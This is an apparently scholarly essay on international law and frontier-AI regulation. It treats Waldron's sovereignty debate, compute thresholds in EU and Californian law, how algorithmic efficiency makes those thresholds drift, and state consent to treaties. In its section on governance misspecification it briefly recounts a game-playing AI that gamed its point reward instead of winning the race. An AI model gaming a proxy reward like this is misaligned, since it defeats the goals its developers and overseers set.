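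His next premise is that governments have no comparable interest in being left alone. If no rule limits how long officials may hold a suspect, the law is defective, and a government that takes legality seriously should help to fix it. Waldron's example is the US Supreme Court's 2004 ruling that federal courts could hear claims from foreigners held at Guantanamo Bay. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the court had sprung a trap on the executive, which had relied on the base being beyond the courts' reach. Waldron replies that the executive's expectation of acting outside the law deserved no protection. He accepts that efficiency and security can conflict with the rule of law, and governments do sometimes need room to act quickly. But a legislature can grant officials discretion openly, which is different from letting them assume it wherever no rule exists.

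The argument then depends on whether a state is more like a citizen or more like a government body. Waldron gives several reasons for thinking it is more like a government body. A person's freedom has value in itself, whereas a state is a legal creation that people set up for their own benefit. States also make international law, through treaties and custom, and do most of the work of carrying it out. International airline rules, for instance, work only because each country's civil aviation laws put them into effect. The evaluator rule would work the same way, with A's officials licensing evaluators and checking on developers, so A would look much more like a regulator than a regulated company.

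Waldron thinks joining a broad multilateral treaty is more like taking part in legislation than making a contract. An opponent might say that states make treaties much as private parties make contracts, and that nobody has to honour the spirit of a contract beyond its terms. Waldron accepts the comparison for many treaties between two states, such as those on trade or borders. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would look like a contract, but it would also resemble legislation because it would set the terms on which most of the world got its AI.

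When states break international law, Waldron prefers to compare them to a police department that is no longer under legal control rather than to delinquent citizens.

Waldron concludes from these premises that a state should not treat gaps and ambiguities in international law as its own protected freedom. Its lawyers should advise it as they would advise an official, without hunting for loopholes. This does not make an unsigned treaty legally binding, or mean that a state needs permission for everything it does. Waldron also thinks a state can prefer its own law to an international text without violating the rule of law. For example, when the United States ratified the Convention Against Torture, it accepted the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only as far as its own constitution already prohibited such treatment. He does object to a state invoking sovereignty to be free of legal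 restraint altogether.

The argument also affects who can demand clear rules. Waldron draws on Edward Rubin, an American legal scholar who argued in 1989 that a legislature can reasonably give an expert agency vague instructions because the agency knows the subject better. States are in a similar position, and they employ many lawyers to keep track of international law. On this view, A couldn't reject an AI treaty merely because it required "adequate evaluation" without setting a pass mark. The developer would have a stronger objection, since Waldron notes that the domestic rule of law protects corporations as well as people. A would have to turn the vague treaty into a reasonably clear statute before it could fairly fine anyone.

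Waldron sees some merit in vagueness. International law allows a state to defend itself against an "imminent" attack, and he prefers this to a rule based on the number of tanks and their distance from the border, because the vaguer word forces governments to think and argue. For similar reasons, he faults Chesterman's work on the Security Council for approaching the rule of law wholly in terms of rules. A compute threshold is like the tank-counting rule. Developers can tell whether it covers them, but applying it doesn't make anyone think about whether a particular model is dangerous.

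### The replies to Waldron

The *European Journal of International Law* published the final article in vol. 22, no. 2 (2011), along with four replies and Waldron's response to them, *The Perils of Exaggeration*.

Besson accepts most of Waldron's argument but thinks it leaves out peoples. Waldron moves from states straight to individuals, whereas Besson thinks sovereignty also protects a people's collective capacity to govern itself. She asks whose law the international rule of law would enforce. A democratic state's voters may require one thing while an international norm, which nobody voted for, requires another. Until international law has better democratic credentials, she says, resistance to it should not be surprising.

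Besson takes her test for when international law deserves obedience from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Roughly, a law has legitimate authority over its subjects if following it helps them do what they already have reason to do, and do it better than they would alone. Besson thinks coordination is one of the best ways to pass this test. The evaluator rule might pass it fairly easily, because A and B could each want dangerous models checked but fear that the other's developers will skip the checks and get ahead. A treaty would let both have what they want. But Besson makes an exception for some matters, where it can be more important that a state decides for itself than that it reaches the best decision.

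Waldron and Besson also disagree about federal states. Waldron uses Medellín's case to argue that the United States has not organised itself well enough to keep its promises. Besson answers that a federal system can also improve the rule of law through extra checks and balances.

Poole (2011), in *Sovereign indignities*, doubts that Waldron's comparison of states to government agencies shows that states owe international law the deep respect he has in mind. Even if states are like agencies, an agency can comply with the law grudgingly. Poole also thinks that Waldron overlooks how international law is organised. This seems right to me, because a domestic agency has a legislature that can cut its budget and courts that can annul its decisions, and nobody holds either power over the United States or China.

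Poole finds the argument weakest where international law and the rule of law conflict, as they did in a case the European Court of Justice decided in 2008. The Security Council had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of terrorism and required states to freeze his assets. The court annulled the EU regulation that froze them because he had had no fair chance to answer the case against him. An international AI body that could order a company to stop training would raise the same problem if the company had no right to a hearing.

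Alexander Somek titled his reply to Waldron *A Bureaucratic Turn?*, and Waldron's view is somewhat bureaucratic. An agency has a mission that someone else gave it. If states are agencies of international law, it is unclear who sets their mission, or what happens when voters want their government to do something else.

The title of David Dyzenhaus's reply, *Positivism and the Pesky Sovereign*, refers to an old puzzle. Thomas Hobbes thought that a sovereign could not be subject to the law, because it could repeal any law that troubled it. Waldron answers by citing the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who showed that a sovereign exists only because certain rules make it one. This answers the logical puzzle but not all of the political problem, since Waldron concedes that some states may be able to free themselves from international norms by refusing to enforce them. In *Kelsen, Heller and Schmitt*,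 Dyzenhaus resists the cynical conclusion that international law merely disguises economic and political interests. He welcomes Eyal Benvenisti's proposal to treat sovereigns as trustees for humanity, though the idea's colonial history is a good reason to be careful about who appoints the trustees.

*Why Sovereigns Are Entitled to (Horizontal) Benefits*, a later critique, comes closer to the sovereignty-based conception. It rests on the idea that states are autonomous and equal members of an international society, so the rule of law should protect them from one another as well as protect individuals from states. The chapter version, *Why Sovereigns Are Entitled to Horizontal Benefits*, uses the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Vladimir Putin justified as protecting Russian speakers in the Donbas region from genocide. A legal answer to Putin has to include Ukraine's rights as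 a state. Waldron can accommodate some of this, since he grants that international legality may protect weak states from strong ones, but he values that protection for the sake of the people who live in the weak states.

Koskenniemi's objection applies to both conceptions. In *From Apology to Utopia* (1989) he argued that international lawyers are always caught between two failures. If they base the law on what states want and do, they can't use it to criticise states and it becomes an apology for power, but if they base it on justice, states can dismiss it as utopian. Lawyers therefore move back and forth between the two, and a competent one can use the accepted principles to defend almost any position. In *The Laws That Rule Us*, he writes that the model that treats treaties as a kind of legislation and states as the subjects of a global society was "never very cogent".

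AI illustrates the indeterminacy of both sovereignty and the rule of law. One state can invoke sovereignty to defend a training run on its territory, and another can invoke it to object when the resulting model breaks into its hospitals' computer systems. The rule of law doesn't settle the dispute either. The first state can ask for a clear prohibition before anyone condemns it, while the second can say that the lack of one is the problem. Specific rules are less indeterminate, however. Once states have agreed on a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a lawyer can still argue about what counts as part of a training run, but not that 10^27 FLOP is below the limit.

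### The two views and the imagined rule

Under both views, A, B and C must follow the evaluator rule if they ratify it, and D, which stayed out, has no duty under the treaty. A believer in sovereignty would say that the three states used their freedom to make a binding promise, as in the *Wimbledon*, and Waldron would say that they acted as lawmakers.

The two views differ on whether D must justify staying out of the treaty. Suppose D offers developers cheap electricity and no evaluators. On the sovereignty-based view it owes nobody an explanation, but on Waldron's view it needs a reason related to law. It would have a good reason if it already ran a stricter licensing system and thought the treaty would weaken it, but a poor one if it stayed out to attract developers who wanted no rules at all, especially since the people at risk include patients in C who have no say in D's decision. C could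 not sue D merely for having a poor reason. The difference would show up indirectly, in how judges interpret any general duties D has towards its neighbours and in whether other governments treat its refusal as respectable.

Gaps in the treaty cause a different disagreement. Suppose a developer in A trains two models with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each and then merges them. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither run crossed the threshold. If the treaty doesn't mention merging, a lawyer who thinks in terms of sovereignty would tell A's government that it can allow this. Waldron would want the lawyer to ask what the threshold is for, and to advise the government to close the gap. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties somewhat supports him, because it requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith and in light of its purpose. The developer is in a different position from A, because if A's statute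 has the same gap, the company may use it until A amends the statute.

Exit is the hardest case for the rule-of-law view. If the treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, A can lawfully leave, whatever its motives, and a believer in sovereignty would have no further objection. But if joining a multilateral treaty is like legislating, leaving it is like repealing a law, and people can reasonably ask what will replace it. A might leave because D's developers were racing ahead, but keep the evaluator rule in its own statutes. Or it might leave so that its largest developer could start an unapproved run the day after the notice expired. Waldron's argument gives grounds for criticising the second exit much more than the first, but no legal means of preventing either.

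### What Washington and Beijing say

American officials have mostly used the language of sovereignty. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. American export controls on advanced chips also apply to foreign companies, which might make the same complaint. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that too many efforts in international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and called for countering Chinese influence in those bodies.

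Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. He said he trusted partly in the independence and sovereignty of nations. He again rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026.

Taken literally, this is an objection to control by international bodies, not to every agreement between governments. The day before Kratsios spoke, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. A year later, his government agreed to the AI dialogue with China. Both suggest the administration will consider international arrangements it helps to design.

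The Chinese government also gives sovereignty high priority, but it is much friendlier to the UN. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 lists respect for sovereignty among its principles and supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI. In September 2025 Xi Jinping announced a Global Governance Initiative with sovereign equality as its first principle and the international rule of law as its second. The Chinese government uses "the rule of law" mainly to mean that states should apply international law without double standards. That is a reasonable demand and an obvious criticism of the United States, but a state could meet it in full while claiming the freedom to act as it likes wherever the law has no rule.

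Neither government's stated position therefore excludes the evaluator rule, if it came in a treaty they had negotiated themselves. The United States would probably object to an international body licensing the evaluators, and China would probably object to a court with compulsory power to settle disputes. A treaty that let each state license its own evaluators and left disputes to negotiation could fit both positions, but it would also leave each government to judge its own developers.

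## Predictability when the technology keeps changing

Suppose A and B did ratify the evaluator rule. A developer deciding this winter whether to build a data centre for a training run in 2029 would want to know whether the rule will cover that run and what the evaluator will require. What developers can build with 10^26 FLOP changes every year, so a limit set at that level may not offer this predictability, even though the number itself is clear.

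### Fuller's eight requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king called Rex who sets out to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. For example, Rex decides cases one by one without general rules, and later writes a code but keeps it secret. Fuller drew a requirement from each failure. Laws must be general, public, prospective (applying only to conduct after their adoption), clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably constant. Officials must also apply them as announced. Fuller thought that a complete failure on any one of these would leave a country without a legal system, though he accepted that partial failures are common.

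Joseph Raz, whose account of authority Besson borrows, argued in a 1977 essay that such requirements matter because people can plan their lives only if they can find out what the law requires and rely on it. He thought a government that surprises people with new rules fails to respect them as people with plans. But he also thought a law could meet these requirements and still be bad, and he compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which helps the knife cut whatever its owner wants to cut. For example, a ban on starting training runs on Tuesdays would largely meet Fuller's requirements but protect nobody.

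The evaluator rule does fairly well too:

| Requirement | Does the evaluator rule meet it? |
|---|---|
| General | Yes: it covers every developer in the participating states, though few train on this scale |
| Public | Partly: states would publish the treaty, but evaluators may have to keep some tests secret |
| Prospective | Yes for new runs; runs already under way need a transitional clause |
| Clear | Partly: the number is clear, but the grounds for approval are not |
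| Consistent | Yes on its own, unless A and B count FLOP differently or reject each other's evaluators |
| Possible to obey | Yes, if enough licensed evaluators exist |
| Constant | Yes for the text, but not for its effect |
| Applied as announced | Unknown until officials in A and B start applying it |

A developer planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP knows that it needs approval, but not how to get it. Before training there is no model to test, so the evaluator has to judge the developer's plans and safeguards. The rule as written would allow an evaluator to reject every application. The treaty, or the statutes under it, would need published grounds for refusal, even if evaluators kept their test questions on biological weapons secret.

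Officials would also have trouble applying the rule as announced because they would depend on the developer's own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews existing threshold regimes and finds that none has an independent technical way to check the compute developers report.

### Who needs to predict what

Developers have the most obvious need for predictability. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and a company that cannot tell what the law will require can hardly prepare to comply. Raz's argument about respect applies to people rather than companies, but it covers the company's managers, whom A might prosecute.

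The public needs to predict whether dangerous models will be checked. A hospital manager in C needs to know whether someone has checked the models that could break into her computers, because that affects how much she should spend on security. She doesn't care how many operations went into a model. If the text of the rule stays the same while dangerous models fall below the threshold, the developer can still predict its obligations, but she can no longer count on those models being checked.

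States have the weakest claim to predictability, if Waldron is right that they are more like officials than citizens. But they still need some idea of how far a treaty might change after they join. B's parliament could reasonably refuse to approve a limit of 10^26 FLOP that a committee might reduce to 10^20 the next year.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and standards, such as "drive safely". The example comes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. The limit is overinclusive because it forbids driving at 60 even when that is safe, and underinclusive because it permits driving at 50 even when that is dangerous. It may still be the better law, because drivers and police can both measure a car's speed.

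"Reasonable care" is the best-known standard. After an accident, a court asks what a careful person would have done in the defendant's place. The standard would never become obsolete if applied to AI, because what counts as careful changes with the technology. But a developer would have to guess what a judge will consider careful years later, with very few decided cases to go on.

The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice between a precise rule and a standard depends partly on how often the law applies. Writing a precise rule takes a lot of work in advance, which is worthwhile if the rule applies to millions of people, as speed limits do. A standard leaves the work to whoever applies it later, which can take less work overall when the conduct is rare and varied. Since only a few companies train frontier models, this seems to favour a standard. But a court usually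 applies a standard such as "reasonable care" after the harm, when C's hospitals have already lost their records, and a duty to get approval before training needs a trigger that the developer can recognise beforehand.

Most governments outside the United States and China have put neither kind of provision into rules that bind frontier developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Most definitions of general-purpose AI, the broad category that includes frontier models, were in guidance and strategy documents, where precision matters least. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define the term.

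### The thresholds in European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

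California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the European figure. The threshold is part of the law's definition of a frontier model, so a developer can't avoid the law by arguing that its model is harmless. The same figure appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in 2023 and Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires developers to get approval before training a model.

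Both thresholds seem to meet Fuller's criteria well, because a developer can estimate its planned compute and see roughly where it stands. The estimate has to cover more than the main training run. The AI Act's recitals (its introductory explanations) also count computation used to generate artificial training data, and California includes later rounds of training. An engineer and a lawyer could still settle these questions quickly, at least for most models.

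### How quickly the effect drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, by improving their algorithms and their training data. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, a model that takes C₀ today will take

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

after *t* years. If the fall is threefold, what took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, after three years. If it is sixfold, the figure is 10^25 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^22. A company could then build a model as capable as the ones the EU had in mind with less than a two-hundredth of the compute that triggers the law.

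The capability level at which the imagined rule requires approval would rise just as fast. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today is well over the threshold. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold a year, developers could train an equally capable model without approval in about eight months, or in about five if it fell sixfold.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, the paper used families of models that a company had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within these families, capability rose by about 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural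 logarithm of compute. At the frontier, better methods added about 0.297 points a year, the same gain as multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or roughly 6.

This rests on only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each, because no others had enough data. The estimates for the three ranged from 1, which means no improvement, to 50.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, February 2026) gives a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability, and estimates a yearly factor of 60 using a weighted average or 16 using the median. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*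 (2026) pools four estimates into a factor of about 2.5, but it mainly concerns the compute needed to run a finished model, which may fall at a different rate.

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years, starting from 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 6 × 10^23 |
| Ho and Besiroglu's 2024 paper | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 |
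| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last row is hard to believe. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would complete 4.6 × 10^19 operations in about 13 hours, so one person could reproduce a model that recently needed a large data centre. Either the rate can't last for three years, or it doesn't hold for models of this size. The middle rows are more plausible, but they don't independently confirm one another, since Ho worked on all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.

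There may also be no single rate. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at much larger scales, a dangerous capability may not reach small training runs as smoothly as the formula implies. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold.

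Some of the apparent efficiency comes from distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. The small model appears to need very little compute if nobody counts what was used to train the large one. A treaty would have to specify who counts it, especially when the two models belong to different companies.

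A legislator should worry more about the range of these estimates than about the best guess. If a treaty cut its threshold to a third every year when it should have cut it to a sixth, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by using more computation for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches duties to this computation, known as inference compute. Two developers could therefore train equally large models and have the same legal duties, even if one uses far more inference compute and gets much more dangerous results.

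### Governance misspecification

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI use the term "governance misspecification" for what happens when a legal rule relies on a proxy that doesn't work. The term comes from a similar problem in AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go with winning. The system learned to drive in circles collecting points, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire. The lawyers argue that legislators make the same mistake when they regulate something easy to measure in place of what they care about. A legislator who tries to control dangerous models by setting a threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes that risk.

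The closest precedent is the American export control on supercomputers, which was meant to keep other countries from using them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, so it raised the figure to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, and then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, about 436 times the original figure. By then, buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, which made any limit on single machines rather pointless, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

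With AI, governments would have to lower the threshold rather than raise it. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that a threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. This is probably harder politically, because each increase in the export limit freed American companies to sell more computers, while each cut in a training threshold would bring in previously exempt companies, which would object. And if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model, governments could no longer rely on controlling compute at all.

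A treaty can go wrong in the same way, and it takes longer to fix. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that the treaty did not cover, because they entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit. The two governments did not agree on wording that covered these missiles until 1979, in a treaty that the United States never ratified.

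The Institute for Law & AI expects compute thresholds to become both overinclusive and underinclusive soon after adoption. The case for underinclusiveness is strong, because capable models can be trained with less and less compute. Whether a fixed threshold also becomes overinclusive depends on its purpose. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and that a dollar buys about 49 percent more chip performance each year. More companies will therefore cross 10^26 FLOP, including some well behind the leaders. A threshold meant to cover only the frontier will then catch too many models. But if the purpose is to check models that can do serious damage, a model above the line in 2029 should be at least as dangerous as one above it in 2026, so it makes sense to keep checking it unless defences have improved.

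### Keeping the threshold up to date

One option is to leave the threshold unchanged. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for this in general terms, saying that law must not chase technology, however fast it moves, because stable law protects freedom and equal justice. Fuller's requirement of constancy partly supports this argument. But a fixed threshold doesn't give the hospital manager in C stable protection. As models below the threshold become more capable, she is less protected each year, even though no legislature decided that she should be.

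**Scheduled review** keeps the compute threshold fixed between set dates. California's law has a mild version, in which a state agency must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions, and the legislature decides whether to act. This approach creates little uncertainty for a training run that starts next month, but much more for a data centre that takes two years to build. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, reviewers would have to cut the evaluator rule's threshold from 10^26 to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two to keep covering that capability. A treaty could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the future cuts in advance, but that would mean assuming that one of the rates in the table will hold. Reviews can also achieve very little. The Institute for Law & AI notes that agencies often treat them as box-checking.

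**A technical annex** puts the number in an attachment that a committee or agency can change without renegotiating the whole treaty. The EU has a domestic version of this, because the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) wants regulators to have similar powers, with an expert panel meeting regularly to revise the limits. (Whether a new number should bind a state that voted against it is a question of consent.)

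If a regulator can update a rule whenever the technology changes, companies can't be sure how long the rule will last. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, designed slower versions that complied and sold them there. A year later the department banned those too, with less than a week's notice. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

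Changing rules that quickly helps close loopholes, and Nvidia could hardly claim that the new rule surprised it. Still, a developer halfway through a legal training run would have a real grievance if the threshold suddenly dropped below the size of that run. An annex could address this by requiring, say, six months' notice, limiting the size of each cut and exempting runs already under way. A long notice period would let some developers rush to start before the deadline, but that seems acceptable if it avoids punishing people under a rule that didn't exist when they acted.

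**Capability tests** directly measure what a model can do, rather than relying on a proxy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. A law could require stronger safeguards for any model that can, for example, break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Such a rule would stay much closer to the law's purpose, and it would catch a cheap model as easily as an expensive one.

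Of the remedies, basing rules on a model's capabilities also reduces certainty the most. A developer knows how much compute it plans to use, but it can only estimate what the finished model will be able to do. Test results also depend on the instructions, software tools and amount of computation that testers give the model. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, after which they no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Regulators would therefore have to replace the tests regularly instead of updating a compute threshold.

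For the evaluator rule, a capability test also comes too late, because the developer needs approval before training starts. It is probably most sensible to use compute to decide who must talk to an evaluator before training, and capability tests to decide what the developer must do with the model afterwards. The compute threshold could then be fairly low, since crossing it would mean some paperwork and a conversation rather than a ban. It would miss dangerous models trained below it, so regulators would also need the power to test smaller models, as the Commission can in Europe by designating them.

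### How much vagueness is acceptable

Even this arrangement would need some vague terms, such as "adequate safeguards". Raz thought that some vagueness in law is unavoidable, and that eliminating all official discretion would be undesirable even if it were possible. Fuller wanted clarity but warned that false clarity can do more harm than honest vagueness. A rule has false clarity, for example, when it relies on a number that has no connection to danger.

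Standards have worked in other fields. The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits contracts "in restraint of trade", and courts have spent more than a century working out what that means. Companies can operate under it because they have lawyers and a large body of decided cases. An AI treaty would start without such cases, but regulators could partly make up for this by publishing guidance and by telling developers, on request, whether a particular plan would be acceptable.

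Whether a standard is predictable enough also depends on who has to follow it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, this could cover anyone who shared a password or checked social media at work, and prosecutors charged several people merely for breaking a website's terms of service before courts narrowed the law. It is reasonable to expect a dozen frontier developers to ask a lawyer before each training run, but hundreds of millions of computer users can't do so before each login.

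The Institute for Law & AI also recommends writing a rule's purpose into its text, so that courts can use it to interpret unclear words. This would help with the developer who merges two models trained below the threshold, if the law left open what counts as a single run. But a stated purpose wouldn't always be enough. A 1992 US law on home copying of digital music excluded recordings on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court admitted that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but ruled against the companies because the wording was plain.

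The court was right to do that, at least where the alternative is to punish a company for something the law plainly allowed. A vague rule is easier to accept when the first consequence of breaking it is mild. If a developer starts a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP without approval, A can fairly fine it straight away, because the rule gave a specific number. If the developer got approval but an official later decides that its safeguards were inadequate, A should first order it to improve them, and fine it only if it refuses.

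## Whose consent is needed, and what happens when it is refused or withdrawn

If a treaty lets a committee lower the compute threshold, a member state can end up with an obligation that its parliament never voted on, while a state that refused to join has no obligation. Whether either result is acceptable depends on the purpose of consent, which international lawyers disagree about.

### How states consent, and how they hold back

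Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state consent by signature, ratification, an exchange of documents or any other means that the negotiating states choose. The choice affects how easily a treaty can fail. If two states agree that signature alone binds them, their governments can complete the treaty at a single meeting. If they choose ratification, each government usually needs approval at home first. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block it. Presidents often avoid this vote by making executive agreements, but a later president can usually withdraw from those more easily.

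A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement made on signing or ratifying that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. Article 19 allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its object and purpose.

Suppose A ratifies the evaluator rule but reserves the right to train models for its armed forces without an evaluator. If B doesn't object within twelve months, the law treats B as having accepted the reservation. Between the two states, the reservation then applies to B as well, so A can't complain if B trains its own military models without approval. If B does object, the part A reserved still doesn't apply between them, though the rest of the treaty does unless B insists otherwise, so objecting gains B very little.

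A might hesitate to make a military reservation that would also free B's armed forces, but that doesn't help C, which has no training runs to exempt. A developer can also sell the same model to an army and a bank, so a military reservation could exempt much of what the rule is meant to cover. An AI treaty could forbid reservations, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals does, but some states might then refuse to join.

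Customary law is harder to reconcile with consent, although a state that persistently objects to a new rule can stay exempt. In 1951, the International Court of Justice found that a supposed ten-mile limit on the width of bays could not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. Some lawyers infer from this exemption that states which did not object must have consented.

Guzman (2011), in *Against Consent*, argues that a state's silence doesn't show that it consents to a customary rule. A state may stay silent for political reasons or because the rule hardly affects it. The theory that custom rests on consent also can't explain why states can't object once a custom exists, or why new states can't object at all. Its defenders sometimes reply that states long ago accepted the process by which custom forms. Guzman calls this "consent-once-removed" at best, and points out that a few European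 states developed most of that process.

*Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law* cites the duty to respect the immunity of foreign heads of state, which binds states without their explicit agreement. A few customary rules, such as the bans on slavery, genocide and torture, bind even persistent objectors. Lawyers call these rules *jus cogens*.

A government that does not want to be bound by a future customary rule on AI should object early and specifically. Michael Kratsios's rejection of global AI governance in 2025 might help the United States argue that it is not bound by a customary rule requiring international bodies to approve training runs. His statement would be much weaker evidence that the United States objected to testing models under American law.

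### The case for requiring consent

The legal philosopher Matthew Lister defended consent in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law* (2011). He drew on John Locke, who thought people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can have political authority over them without their consent. The usual objection to Locke's view is that hardly any citizens consented to their government, and most can't easily leave.

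Lister argued that actual consent is both possible and appropriate for cooperation between states. There are fewer than 200 states, and they have staff to read treaties and a formal act for accepting them. A state can also usually manage without joining a particular treaty. He made an exception for *jus cogens*, narrowly understood, which others may enforce without a state's consent.

This is a good argument for letting a state stay out of a postal treaty, but it is weaker if D's refusal endangers patients in C, because Locke also thought that people without a common government had no right to harm one another. A follower of Locke could defend D's right to reject the evaluator rule while denying that D may expose C to any risk it likes.

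Besson notes that in domestic law, consent no longer makes a law valid or gives it authority. But in *Law Beyond the State*, a reply to the legal philosopher Liam Murphy, she proposes a democratic argument for state consent as an exception to international law's authority. On this view, a sound international rule can have authority in general and still have to give way when a democratic people has not agreed to it. A refusal by D would then carry more weight if its voters had debated the treaty than if a dictator had rejected it. This distinction would be hard to write into a treaty, because someone would have to decide which governments count as democratic.

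Guzman discusses three more practical defences of consent and finds all of them overstated.

Nobody can reliably force a state to obey international law, which seems a good reason to have only rules that states accept. Guzman argues that requiring consent improves compliance partly by keeping out demanding rules. A law requiring people to breathe would be obeyed perfectly but would change nothing. Soldiers commit war crimes in almost every major war, but the prohibition is worth having if they commit fewer because of it. Consent also doesn't guarantee compliance. Many developing countries accepted TRIPS, an agreement on patents and copyright, only because they could not join the World Trade Organization without it, and compliance has been a problem ever since.

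The compliance defence is strongest for A and B, because hardly anyone could make the United States or China follow a rule it had rejected. It is weaker for a small state that depends on imported chips.

Although a rule that outsiders impose may seem illegitimate to those who have to follow it, almost no other system of government requires unanimity. Guzman thinks people would rightly call a parliament undemocratic if any small group of its members could block any law.

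Every state's acceptance of a rule is fairly good evidence that the rule serves all of them. Guzman agrees, but he thinks requiring every state's consent blocks too many good rules along with the bad ones. He also points out that consent does not protect outsiders. The members of OPEC, the group of oil exporters, all consented to their arrangement, and most other countries pay more for oil because of it.

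### The case against

Guzman's argument depends on distinguishing a rule's total gain from how states share it. A state will consent only if its own share is positive, even if the rule would make the world much better off. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose. A system that needs everyone's consent permits only Pareto improvements, so it blocks many changes that would do more good than harm.

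Suppose, with invented figures, that the evaluator rule costs A 10 units in delays and lost sales but gives it 4 in safety, while B gains 3 and C gains 9. The three states together gain 6, but A refuses because it loses 6. If C paid A 7 units, A would gain 1 overall, C would still gain 2, and all three could agree.

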